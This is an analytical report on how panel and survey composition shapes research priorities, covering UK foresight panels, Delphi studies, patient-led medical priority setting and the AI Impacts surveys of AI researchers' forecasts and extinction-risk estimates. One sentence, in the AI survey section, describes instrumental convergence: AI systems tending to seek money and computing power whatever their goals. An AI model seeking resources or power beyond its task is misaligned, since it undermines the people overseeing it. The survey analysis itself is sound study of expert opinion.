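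Some companies may have stayed away because they saw little benefit. Speakers at a discussion summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000) said it had been fairly easy to get the message across to government and universities, but much harder to convince industrialists. Small and medium-sized firms, in particular, wanted tangible outcomes and evidence. POST had found three years earlier that the message was reaching neither the boardrooms of large companies nor smaller companies. If companies did stay away because they saw little benefit, better lists would solve only part of the problem, because many of the newly listed firms would not reply.

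Researchers know little about how small firms think about the future. Vecchiato notes that most studies of foresight and innovation have looked at large companies and that work on smaller ones remains limited. The existing studies also examine how firms plan for themselves, not what they would tell a national panel.

### Do different groups give different answers?

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) compares groups of respondents within the German technology Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998. Both surveys asked people to rate their own knowledge of each topic, and those who claimed to know more were more optimistic. Among those with the highest self-ratings, people working in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. This gap was widest on whether an innovation would be realised, how new it was, and whether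 the country could take the lead in exploiting it commercially.

Tichy's explanation is that insiders are personally involved in a technology and underestimate how hard it is to put into practice and spread. He recommends a mix of people with different levels and kinds of knowledge, from different sorts of organisation. He does not conclude that organisers should drop insiders or that self-rating is useless.

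Adding business people like those in Tichy's data to a panel of academics would make the panel more optimistic, so it would not correct academic over-optimism. But Austria's organisers had looked for people with reputations, chairs and prizes, so the business respondents were probably well established. Founders trying to sell a first product might be even more optimistic, or they might be less so because a year of refusals had taught them how slowly customers change their habits.

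The optimistic respondents may also have been right. The Austrian statements looked 15 years ahead from 1998, and Tichy published his analysis in 2002, so he could compare the Austrian respondents with one another but not with the final outcomes. Insiders may underestimate obstacles, as he argues, which would fit what is known about how people forecast their own projects. But they may also know about progress that outsiders have not heard of. Someone would have to check the statements against what happened to tell these explanations apart.

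Tichy also found that the bias was larger for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. In a panel made up only of top specialists, such ideas could therefore rank above more original ones. The Austrian data could be used to check whether this happened, because the questionnaire asked how important each innovation was and Tichy could sort respondents by type of employer. It should therefore be possible to rank the statements separately for companies, universities and administration. The differences Tichy stresses concern prospects and novelty, which are only indirectly related to priorities.

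*Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight* (Förster and von der Gracht, 2014) makes a more direct comparison, using the scores and written comments that people inside and outside a company gave in a Delphi survey. It reports several statistically significant differences between the two groups and recommends consulting different people for different strategic purposes. A company that asks only its own staff can therefore expect some answers to change if it asks outsiders. However, statistically significant differences may still be too small to alter a decision, and the outsiders in a company's survey are a different group from the small firms missing from a national one.

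Panellists' personal traits matter as well as their employer. Spickermann, von der Gracht and Zimmermann (2014), in *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection*, ran a real-time Delphi on the future of multimodal mobility (journeys that combine several kinds of transport) and studied which panellists tended to choose the ends of the scale. Panellists' values had a significant effect on these extreme answers, and the effect of environmental values varied with age. Expertise mattered mainly in combination with other traits.

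This habit can change a ranking. Suppose three panellists prefer topic B and give it 7 out of 10, with 5 for topic A. A fourth prefers A and gives it 10, with 1 for B. Topic A wins with an average of 6.25 to 5.5, although three of the four preferred B. A panel evenly balanced between universities, companies and officials could still produce this result if the people with strong views mostly favoured the same side. Two companies in the same sector may also differ more from each other than either does from a university.

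### From a panel's list to public money

POST's review contains the strongest evidence that a gap in a priority list had consequences. It says that nanotechnology, among other areas, was missing from the lists, and that this appeared to be a "fatal handicap" in competing for support. The government had tied several funds to the priorities, including Foresight Challenge, which offered £40 million over three years for joint research by universities and industry. Its first round attracted over 500 applications and paid for 24. With about 20 applicants for each award, a proposal on an unlisted topic had little chance. LINK also switched entirely to foresight priorities, and had started 15 new projects since 1995 with £67.5 million of public funding over their lifetime.

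POST warned that such rules could freeze the agenda as it stood in 1994 or earlier. This would be hardest on young companies, which are more likely to work on something the panels had not yet heard of. The Royal Society had raised a similar worry in 1995, when it warned against assuming that topics outside the panels' mainstream interests were less important.

It is unclear whether nanotechnology dropped out because the wrong people were on the panels. Even panel members, who had no obvious reason to admit it, accepted that the priorities came out of a "somewhat subjective process" influenced by the membership and the time available, which was less than a year. This does not establish that nanotechnology companies were absent, or that their presence would have put the topic on the list. The subject also cut across materials, electronics and medicine, so the division into sectors may have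 hurt its chances as much as the choice of members did.

The programme had less effect on overall research funding than the government claimed. Officials pointed out that a large part of the research councils' budgets went to areas related to foresight priorities. POST replied that this would probably have happened anyway and that the programme had made a difference mostly at the margins. A topic left off the list was therefore at a serious disadvantage in competitions restricted to listed topics, but much less so elsewhere.

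A convincing test would ask two panels that differed only in their share of young companies to rank the same topics. The UK did not run such a test. Tichy, Förster and von der Gracht, and Spickermann and colleagues measured differences in answers, while POST traced what happened to a topic that was not on the list. One can reasonably argue from these findings that missing firms lead to the wrong priorities and then to wasted money, but nobody has measured the whole effect.

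### Established firms and commercial interests

Large companies can dominate a foresight exercise even when it has plenty of business members. The Royal Society saw no reason to think that the British panels lacked balance, but it said it had "sufficient anecdotal evidence" that someone had tried to align panel findings with the interests of a single organisation. It did not name the organisation or describe the evidence, so the claim is hard to assess. Both statements could be true, because a balanced panel can still follow the member with the most staff to draft papers. Concern about dominant individuals was also one reason Austria chose a large Delphi survey over small expert committees.

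The same concern arose over Dutch energy policy in the 2000s, when the government invited companies, researchers and officials to help plan a transition to sustainable energy. Kern and Smith (2008) warned that the existing energy industry could capture the process, and Hendriks (2008) criticised it for involving too few people other than policy and business insiders. These case studies can show who had influence, but not which technologies a programme led by newcomers would have chosen, because the Netherlands had no such programme for comparison.

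One objection to including innovative firms is that they have interests too. A start-up that makes soft grippers will tell the ministry that soft grippers are the future, and it may sincerely believe this, because its investors would leave otherwise. Tichy's finding about business experts gives the objection some support. A panel made up mostly of start-ups might replace the caution of established firms with promotion of the start-ups' own products.

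The objection applies to everyone else too. University researchers gain when a panel recommends more research. The Royal Society, whose fellows are mostly scientists, argued in its comments on the programme against any cut in funding for basic science. Gill spoke for farmers. If a financial stake disqualified panellists, the ministry would be left with people who know little about picking robots.

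How much the company's stake matters depends on the question. The gripper company's interest is a reason to discount its prediction that half of all orchards will use robots by 2035, or at least to check its earlier predictions. But when the company says that small firms cannot afford the safety tests required to sell a robot, its interest is part of what the ministry wanted to find out. The ministry should still ask what the tests cost, and ask the established manufacturers whether they want the tests kept.

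## How do priorities change when users are asked?

The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where several teams have compared the research that patients and clinicians want with the research that scientists do. Clinicians count as users here because they rely on research to choose treatments.

### Osteoarthritis of the knee

The best-known comparison concerns osteoarthritis of the knee. In *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000) looked for published and unpublished studies of treatments and found that 550 (59%) dealt with drugs and 238 (26%) with surgery. To find the published studies, they searched electronic databases and the reference lists of earlier reviews, and wrote to members of an international osteoarthritis research society, as they describe in *Epidemiology of research into interventions for the treatment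 of osteoarthritis* (2000).

Testing Treatments' *Questions that are important for patients* describes how researchers used focus groups and then a postal survey to find out what users wanted. Patients, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners met in separate groups. All four groups said they did not want more company-sponsored trials comparing yet another anti-inflammatory drug with a placebo. Patients wanted better tests of physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the disease. Of the 67 people who answered the survey, 24 (36%) put knee replacement first and 14 (21%) chose education and advice.

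Those two choices leave 29 of the 67 respondents, so at most 43% can have put drugs first, whereas 59% of studies were about drugs. The survey was small, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points. There was also little sign of a mismatch over surgery, which was the most popular first choice and the second most studied kind of treatment.

Users' priorities for future research are also different from their judgments of past research. Someone who thinks 550 drug studies are enough may rank drugs last and still believe that most of those studies were worth doing. The survey is much better evidence of where users would spend the next pound than of how they would have divided the whole budget.

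### The James Lind Alliance

The knee study helped inspire the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that began in 2004. It sets up partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. More than 150 partnerships had published their priorities by the time *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* appeared in 2024.

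*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes how a partnership works. It starts with an open survey asking people which questions about the condition they want research to answer. Staff combine similar questions and discard any that recent systematic reviews have already settled. A vote, usually online, then cuts the remaining questions to 30 at most. At a final workshop, patients, carers and clinicians rank these in small groups, swap groups at least once, and then agree on a top ten together.

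Crowe and colleagues counted the treatments mentioned in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, which covered conditions such as asthma, schizophrenia and pressure ulcers. They did the same for a random sample of 1,682 studies registered between 2003 and 2012 and recruiting in the UK. The table uses the corrected figures from their erratum.

| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
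|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, social care, diet and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |
| Treatments mentioned | 126 | 1,069 | 798 |

Drugs made up 58% of the treatments across all the trials, almost the same share as in the knee study. Companies account for most of the gap, which is unsurprising because they can sell a drug more easily than an exercise class. But charities and public funders also gave drugs twice the share that the partnerships did.

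Two features of the method probably exaggerate the difference. First, the third row, which covers education, therapies and other treatments, includes priorities that name no particular treatment. One example is which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, where the answer might be a drug. Second, before anyone votes, partnerships discard questions that reviews have already answered. Drug questions are probably the most likely to be discarded, since drugs get the most trials.

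National Elf Service's *(Mis)alliances in treatment research priorities* points out that trial registries also cover research on social care and how services are run poorly, a limitation Crowe and colleagues acknowledge. This could explain part of the difference in the third row, but it would not explain the large difference between companies and public funders within the same registry.

### Later comparisons

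Newer studies have mostly matched individual projects to a list of priorities. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) compared 452 British grants from 2020 to 2025, worth £113 million in total, with 23 questions that children, survivors, families and professionals had chosen.

The top question, about finding effective and kinder treatments, was a main or secondary aim of 365 projects worth £94.2 million. The third, about whether families get the psychological, practical and financial support they need, received about £0.74 million. Five questions received no funding, including how to make being in hospital a better experience, which the children themselves had ranked first.

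Funders and families therefore appeared to agree on the most important question. But "effective and kinder treatments" is broad enough to include much laboratory work, and 85% of the projects that counted towards it were pre-clinical, so they had not reached patients. The children's first choice may also be a poor fit for a research grant, because a hospital could pay for most of their examples (better food, internet, toys and open visiting) without a study.

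Two other comparisons found that only a minority of research addressed agreed priorities. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* (2015) found that about 20% of research addressed the top ten questions of patients on or near kidney dialysis, with similar shares across journals, trial registries and funders. *Mapping the gap* (2025) reported 24% for emergency care research in the Western Cape, South Africa, although a wider group of stakeholders set those priorities.

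It is hard to judge whether these percentages are low without a benchmark. If there were 100 sensible questions about dialysis and researchers spread their work evenly, the top ten would get 10% of it, and 20% would be a sign that researchers were giving them extra attention. Neglected topics are better evidence of a mismatch. Four of the ten dialysis priorities received almost no research, as did five of the 26 questions in the Western Cape.

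All these studies compare what users say with what researchers do. Crowe and colleagues conclude that researchers prefer drug research, but the trials they run also depend on what funders will pay for. A researcher who would prefer to study physiotherapy may run drug trials because grants are available for them. It would be better to ask users and researchers the same question, but few studies had done this when Oliver and Gray (2006) searched the literature for *A bibliography of research reports about patients', clinicians' and researchers' priorities*. Judging from titles and abstracts, they found 344 relevant reports, of which six compared patients' priorities with researchers' and three compared clinicians' with researchers'.

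Direct comparisons sometimes find that patients and professionals have similar priorities. In *Cutting the research pie* (2011), patients, carers and health professionals divided an imaginary research budget among the psychological and social problems of people with blood cancers. The groups' rankings were similar, although patients gave more weight to finding people at risk of such problems and professionals to testing psychological therapies. *Top 10 research priorities in colorectal cancer* (2022) reports that patients and professionals in a German partnership on bowel cancer had different priorities. Clinicians' priorities can therefore stand in for those of patients on some conditions but not on others, and there is no obvious way to know which without asking both groups.

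### Users of technology

There is much less evidence of this kind about technology. Hussler, Muller and Rondé (2011) compared experts and lay people in a Delphi survey on nuclear energy. Such a comparison can show that the two groups disagree, but not which is right. It also treats lay people as one group, although they may disagree among themselves. Université Côte d'Azur's *Assessing the perception of nuclear risk* reports that perceptions vary with training and differ between students of literary and scientific subjects.

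*The participation of lifeworld experts in Delphi processes* draws on a systematic review of Delphi studies that included "lifeworld experts", people who know a subject from their own lives rather than their profession. It concludes that the make-up of a panel and the way organisers handle its diversity affect the results. Adding growers to a panel of robot engineers may therefore achieve little if the questionnaire uses terms that only engineers understand.

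The strongest claims for asking users come from product development and concern an unusual group that Eric von Hippel described in 1986 as lead users. They have a need today that much of the market will have later, and they expect to gain a lot from meeting it. In the orchard example, a lead user might be a grower on a wet hillside who cannot find pickers and has already bolted a fan to the robot's camera to clear the leaves. Most growers do not need the fan yet, but they will if they buy the same robot and have a rainy autumn.

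*Performance assessment of the lead user idea-generation process for new product development* (Lilien, Morrison and colleagues, 2002) compared 3M projects that sought ideas from lead users with projects that used the company's traditional methods. Forecast sales for the average lead-user project were more than eight times those for the average traditional project of the same period. 3M also expected each lead-user project it funded to create a major new product line.

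These were forecasts, not actual sales. Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, argue that the measure of performance was too subjective and personal to be reliable. They also doubt that the lead-user method was distinct from the methods it supposedly outperformed. If people at 3M were excited about the new method, their enthusiasm could have raised both the forecasts and the quality of the ideas.

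An earlier test is more useful here because other users judged the results. In *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, Urban and von Hippel identified lead users of software for designing printed circuit boards and used what they learned from them to develop product concepts. They then showed the concepts to a representative sample of users, who strongly preferred them.

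Even if we fully accept the 3M result, only part of it applies to national priorities. It supports the idea that some users know of valuable problems that a developer has overlooked, so a ministry that wants topics for its questionnaire has good reason to visit the grower with the fan. But 3M was choosing products to sell, so it could ignore anyone who would not buy them. A ministry also has to consider the seasonal pickers, who will never buy a robot and may lose their jobs to one. It also cannot check its choice against sales figures, as a company can.

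### Why users ask for different things

The simplest explanation is that users know about problems that developers do not see. A grower knows how long it takes to install a robot, train the staff and rescue the harvest when the robot breaks down. *It's not evidence, it's insight* (2016) describes a close parallel in how patients contribute to decisions at NICE, the British body that assesses treatments for the health service. Trials of psoriasis drugs often measure the percentage reduction in the area of affected skin, but patients told NICE that they cared about whether the psoriasis was visible. Oliver and Gray report a similar case in rheumatoid arthritis, where patients added fatigue and disturbed sleep to the research agenda.

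These examples show that users notice effects that standard measures miss. They do not show how often this changes the top-ranked topic, and none of the studies measured installation or training costs. The claim that technology users would reorder national priorities because of such costs is therefore plausible but untested.

Researchers may also favour problems that their own methods can solve. Crowe and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the mismatch, because a drug trial is usually easier to design, run and interpret than a trial of psychological therapy or a new way of organising care. For example, it is easier to hide from patients whether they are taking a real pill or a placebo than whether they are seeing a physiotherapist. The high share of drugs in non-commercial trials fits this explanation. But neither Crowe and colleagues nor the knee study asked researchers why they chose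 their topics, so habit, funding or a sincere belief in drugs would explain that high share equally well.

Funding rules seem to have a large effect on what gets studied. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of British trials that non-commercial funders had supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the charities mostly chose among proposals that researchers sent in, and their trials concentrated on drugs, cancer and heart disease. The health departments and the National Health Service mostly decided on questions first and then invited researchers to answer them, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and a much wider range of health problems. The funders had different responsibilities, which could explain some of the contrast, but these broader trials suggest that British researchers were able to study more than drugs.

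A third explanation is that researchers never think of some of the topics users want. The clearest example comes from the asthma partnership. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said that without the partnership nobody would have discovered how much support there was for research on breathing exercises. A funder then paid for a randomised trial. This is a single case, and Holgate was giving his view of what would have happened otherwise, but it is consistent with the ranking example, in which a topic that nobody proposes cannot win at any weighting.

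A partnership starts with an open question, so users can add topics before anyone votes. If a national Delphi survey invites users only to score statements written by experts, they can influence how topics are ranked but not which topics are on the list.

### Objections to asking users

Many researchers worry that users know only their present needs. For example, a grower asked about harvesting might request a lighter ladder, when a researcher could see that robots will soon make ladders unnecessary. *Public priorities for osteoporosis and fracture research* (2017) lists two beliefs that may make organisers reluctant to involve patients: that patients would shift attention away from basic science, and that researchers are best placed to identify priorities.

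The medical evidence gives this worry only limited support. In the childhood cancer exercise, the children's own top five included why children develop cancer and whether it could be prevented, a question scientists study almost entirely in the laboratory. People can evidently care about problems outside their own experience. In the knee study, many respondents wanted research on surgery, although Oliver and Gray note that few of them had had any.

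Patients at least know the disease, but the objection is stronger when a technology has no users yet. It seems unlikely that orchard owners or hospitals in 1994 would have asked the British foresight panels for nanotechnology, so inviting more users might not have helped fill that gap. Lead users help only if they already face a problem. For very early research, a panel has to rely mostly on scientists and on companies close to the science.

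The users who turn up may also be unrepresentative. Oliver and Gray cite a systematic review which found that the more successful efforts to involve the public worked with "well networked consumers" and gave them information and support. This is a sensible way to get useful answers, but it favours the well connected, as co-nomination does. A growers' association can send someone to every meeting, and that person will probably know more about large orchards than small ones.

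The James Lind Alliance tries to limit this problem. Partnerships record voters' age, gender and similar details to see which groups are taking part, and neutral facilitators try to give everyone in the workshop a fair share of the time. The Alliance also expects participants to be open about vested interests, according to *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* (2023). The volunteers are still not a random sample. Urban and von Hippel's approach comes closer, because it lets unrepresentative people propose ideas and asks a representative sample to judge them.

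When the users they ask are unrepresentative, organisers can publish each group's ranking separately. Expert panels are unrepresentative too, but two unrepresentative groups do not necessarily balance each other, as the examples of errors that fail to cancel showed. In the partnership that Bish and colleagues studied, the children's first choice ranked sixth in the combined list. Without a record of what the children wanted, Bish and colleagues could not have reported that the children's first choice had received no money.

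Cost is a more practical objection. *Participatory Approaches to Foresight and Priority-Setting in Innovation Networks* (Brummer, 2010) presents several exercises for Finnish industry and international research programmes. They involved mainly science and technology experts from universities, companies and government, and left out bodies with less direct influence, such as campaigning groups. Brummer notes that the deadlines and budgets of such networks are often too tight for wide participation. That is a reasonable excuse for companies planning joint research, but less so for a government spending public money on a whole sector, especially as an open survey at the start costs far less than a seat on every panel.

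The most fundamental objection is that a difference in priorities may reflect values rather than error. If patients want research on physiotherapy and scientists want research on drugs, the scientists are not necessarily wrong, because a new drug might do patients more good than the trial they asked for. The comparisons by Tallon, Crowe and their colleagues cannot rule this out, because they measured what people wanted, not how much anyone benefited.

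Supporters of user participation have two answers, both of which appear in *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research* (2020). The first is that people who bear the burden of a disease have a right to help decide what scientists study. On this view, the disagreement is about values, and that is a reason to include users, because researchers have no special authority on how much a night's sleep matters compared with a smaller patch of psoriasis.

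The second answer is that research which addresses users' real problems is more likely to be put into practice, so the same money achieves more. This is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is weak. Oliver and Gray report that advocates of public involvement assert or believe it. To test it, someone would have to follow projects from users' lists and similar projects from other sources, and compare how many of each changed how clinicians treat patients.

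Funders could provide some of the data for such a test, but few seem to collect it. *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care* (2025) found that large health funders in Britain, Canada and the United States do not appear to report how much of their research addresses priorities set by patients. They could publish this figure without having to follow the patients' list. The funders of childhood cancer research may have had good reasons for spending less than 1% of their money on the third priority, but publishing the figure would at least let families ask what they were.

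## Whom do surveys of published AI researchers reach, and who answers?

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask for forecasts. Policymakers often cite the forecasts of when machines will be able to do everything people can and how likely this is to end in catastrophe. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, which surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It published the 2024 results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

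*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, summarises the results of an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. As a group, the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5%. The answers date from December 2024, so they were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

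### The surveys and their lists

To calculate its HLMI date, AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asks others for the probability that it will exist by each of three fixed dates. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. The result describes the group's combined uncertainty, and hardly anyone may have named that year.

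Other teams have run similar surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–13 survey that combined four groups of people with an interest in AI. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey, designed to study researchers' attitudes rather than collect predictions. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer critics, puts that survey's response rate at 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations.

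| Survey | Sampling frame | Invited | Replied | 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | People at AI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, 100 most-cited AI authors | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 3,030 | 524 (17%) | 2060 |
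| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | AI researchers | about 100,000 | about 4,250 (4%) | mainly attitudes |

The dates in the last column are not strictly comparable because the surveys defined human-level AI differently. AI Impacts asks about every task, Zhang and colleagues asked about 90% of economically relevant tasks, and Müller and Bostrom asked about most human professions.

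Wording matters a great deal even within one survey. In 2024 AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, which sounds much the same as HLMI. According to Portfolio, the 50% date for that question was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. AI Impacts assigns such alternative questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should be similar, and the gap must come almost entirely from the question. No known effect of the respondents' make-up is close to that large.

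The response rate in the AI Impacts series has halved since 2016, while the invitation list has grown about twelvefold. Grace cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%. By that standard, 15% in 2023 was good and 10% in 2024 was ordinary. The comparison suggests that the organisers' effort was adequate, but it does not show that the people who replied were typical.

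The 2024 list also included people invited by mistake. AI Impacts removed them from its 2,052 respondents, which left 1,580, so 23% of those who replied were ineligible. If the same share of all invitations went to ineligible people, the response rate among eligible authors was still about 10%. But ineligible people were probably less inclined to answer a survey about AI. If so, they made up more than 23% of the list, and the response rate among eligible authors was higher than 10%.

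### Who does not reply

Response rates in Müller and Bostrom's survey differed widely between the four groups. The rate was 65% among people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, another term for human-level AI), 49% among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29% among the 100 most-cited authors and 10% among members of the Greek association. As a result, the AGI conference group supplied 42% of the answers, although it received only 20% of the invitations. This group also gave the earliest date for a 50% chance of human-level AI, with a median of 2040, while the medians of the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050. The median for all 170 respondents was also 2040, and it would probably have been later if every group had replied at the same rate.

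To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them for an answer and got three. Even if all three had agreed with the original respondents, that would have ruled out only a very large difference, because there is a 5% chance of three such answers when 63% of non-respondents disagree. People who give in to a personal request may also be more like the original respondents than the 25 who still refused.

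Zhang and colleagues instead used public records, which also cover people who didn't reply. They found that respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. An h-index of 20 means that 20 of a researcher's papers have each been cited at least 20 times. Their survey therefore had too few established researchers and too few people from companies. Company researchers who hadn't published enough had already been left off the invitation list, and those who were invited were less likely to reply. Public records cannot show how the missing people would have answered, though.

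AI Impacts looked up the available details of many people who did not respond to its 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia at about 84%.

Women made up around 10% of the population surveyed but responded at 66% of the overall rate, so they supplied about 6.6% of the answers. Their weight in any average is therefore too small by about 0.034, and the resulting error is 0.034 times the difference between women's and men's average answers. For example, if women on average gave HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 and men gave it 50%, the survey's figure would be too high by about a third of a percentage point. Women did expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but too few of them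 were on the list for their low response rate to change the headline results.

Education in Asia could matter more, because it was associated with a very large difference in forecasts. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. If 40% of the people on the 2023 list had studied in Asia and they responded at 84% of the overall rate, they would have supplied 33.6% of the answers, which is 6.4 points too few. If they still expected HLMI 44 years earlier than everyone else, the average date would be about 2.8 years too late. This estimate is rough, since the gap may have narrowed since 2016 and AI Impacts averages probability curves instead of dates.

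The direction of the bias is clearer than its size. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia again expected HLMI earlier, and they gave a higher median risk of extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts points out that a sample with the right proportion of them would produce earlier forecasts and higher risk estimates. Critics of the survey usually worry that it already makes AI look too close and too dangerous.

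The 44-year gap also shows how much a survey's results can depend on who is on the list. All these respondents had published at the same two conferences, and many had presumably read the same papers, yet their answers differed this widely depending on where they had gone to university. Nobody knows whether the cause was culture, the kind of work they did or how they understood the question. It would be surprising if people outside those conferences all shared the respondents' average view.

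### The argument over the 5% figure

The fiercest criticism has been about risk. When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey might have been biased towards alarm. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers take AI risk very seriously, a commenter objected more specifically that about 85% of those invited had not answered, and that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey.

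The commenter's impression that most researchers were less worried came from conversations with two computer science professors. That is much weaker evidence than 2,778 answers, but the objection about the 85% who did not answer does not depend on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in reply how large the bias was likely to be.

AI Impacts has published enough detail to estimate roughly how large a gap in response rates would distort the median. On one set of questions, the 45th percentile of the answers was 5%, so at least 55% of respondents put the risk at 5% or more. If exactly 55% did, the true share among everyone on the list could be only 50%, provided that 16.5% of the people who held this view replied and 13.5% of the others did. With a gap wider than these three points, the true median would be below 5%. Such a gap is plausible, because the response rates of women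 and of people educated in Asia differed from the average by 34% and 16%, respectively.

Even if researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would still make up 29% of the list, compared with 55% of respondents. Response bias could therefore easily change the exact median, but only an extraordinary one would make concern about extinction a fringe view among published researchers.

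Grace has several replies to the suspicion that people worried about AI were especially likely to answer the survey. One is that most people didn't know what it was about, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could still recognise the organisers, some of whom have links to groups concerned with AI risk. To test whether this affected who responded, Grace's team sent out the 2022 survey under various names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because the team was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, but a strong attraction to one logo should have been visible.

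About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all of them had put the risk below 5%, which is very unlikely, including them would have reduced the share of answers at 5% or more from 55% to about 47%, which could shift the median but would not eliminate the concern.

Very few people dropped out after starting the survey. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Nearly everyone answered some version of the questions on extinction. Some readers had thought most respondents skipped them, because AI Impacts sent each question to only a fraction of respondents.

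Grace also uses the low dropout rate as evidence about people who never started the survey. If researchers disliked the subject enough to avoid the survey, one would expect more of those who did start to leave when extinction came up. This inference is reasonable but weak, because people who have already answered several pages have a reason to carry on. AI Impacts pays respondents $50, and someone who finds a question silly may well enter 0% and finish.

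Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median risk estimate was also 5%. People for whom AI risk was a cause cannot have produced this result, because the calculation leaves them out. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them had given the highest answers in the survey, removing them would lower the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers.

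Field (2025) found something similar in a survey of 111 AI experts about arguments over AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money and computing power. This is a basic concept in writing about AI risk, so most of these experts were evidently unfamiliar with that literature.

Comparing respondents by how much they had thought about the subject does not remove every kind of selection. Someone who has barely considered superhuman machines may still be anxious about technology in general, or may enjoy speculating, and either trait could affect both the decision to reply and the answer. Some researchers decline because they object to the exercise. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to avoid effects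 they expected from such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Twelve people out of almost 18,000 are too few to establish how common such objections are, but their explanations show that bias can come from sceptics refusing as well as from worried people volunteering.

The other answers to the 2024 survey look little like those of campaigners. Asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose faster progress, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Headlines about the median risk left out this combination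 of optimism and concern, which may be why some readers found the figure implausible.

Zhang and colleagues sampled authors from the same two conferences as AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, and had the same response rate as the 2022 survey. But AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% on a similar question about extremely bad outcomes, where AI Impacts found 5%. Neither the choice of conferences nor the response rate easily explains the difference. It may be due to the wording, or the two surveys may have attracted different people from much the same population.

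### Would fewer, better-paid respondents help?

The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested instead inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offering each of them $100 to respond. The about $138,000 that AI Impacts paid respondents would then cover 1,380 responses, a response rate of almost 35%.

This would be a sensible trade if the extra money mostly attracted people who were too busy or indifferent to answer for $50. As the earlier examples showed, 2,778 answers with a systematic bias can be less useful than a much smaller random sample. But $100 means more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer at a large company, so the higher payment might bring in more of the people who already reply.

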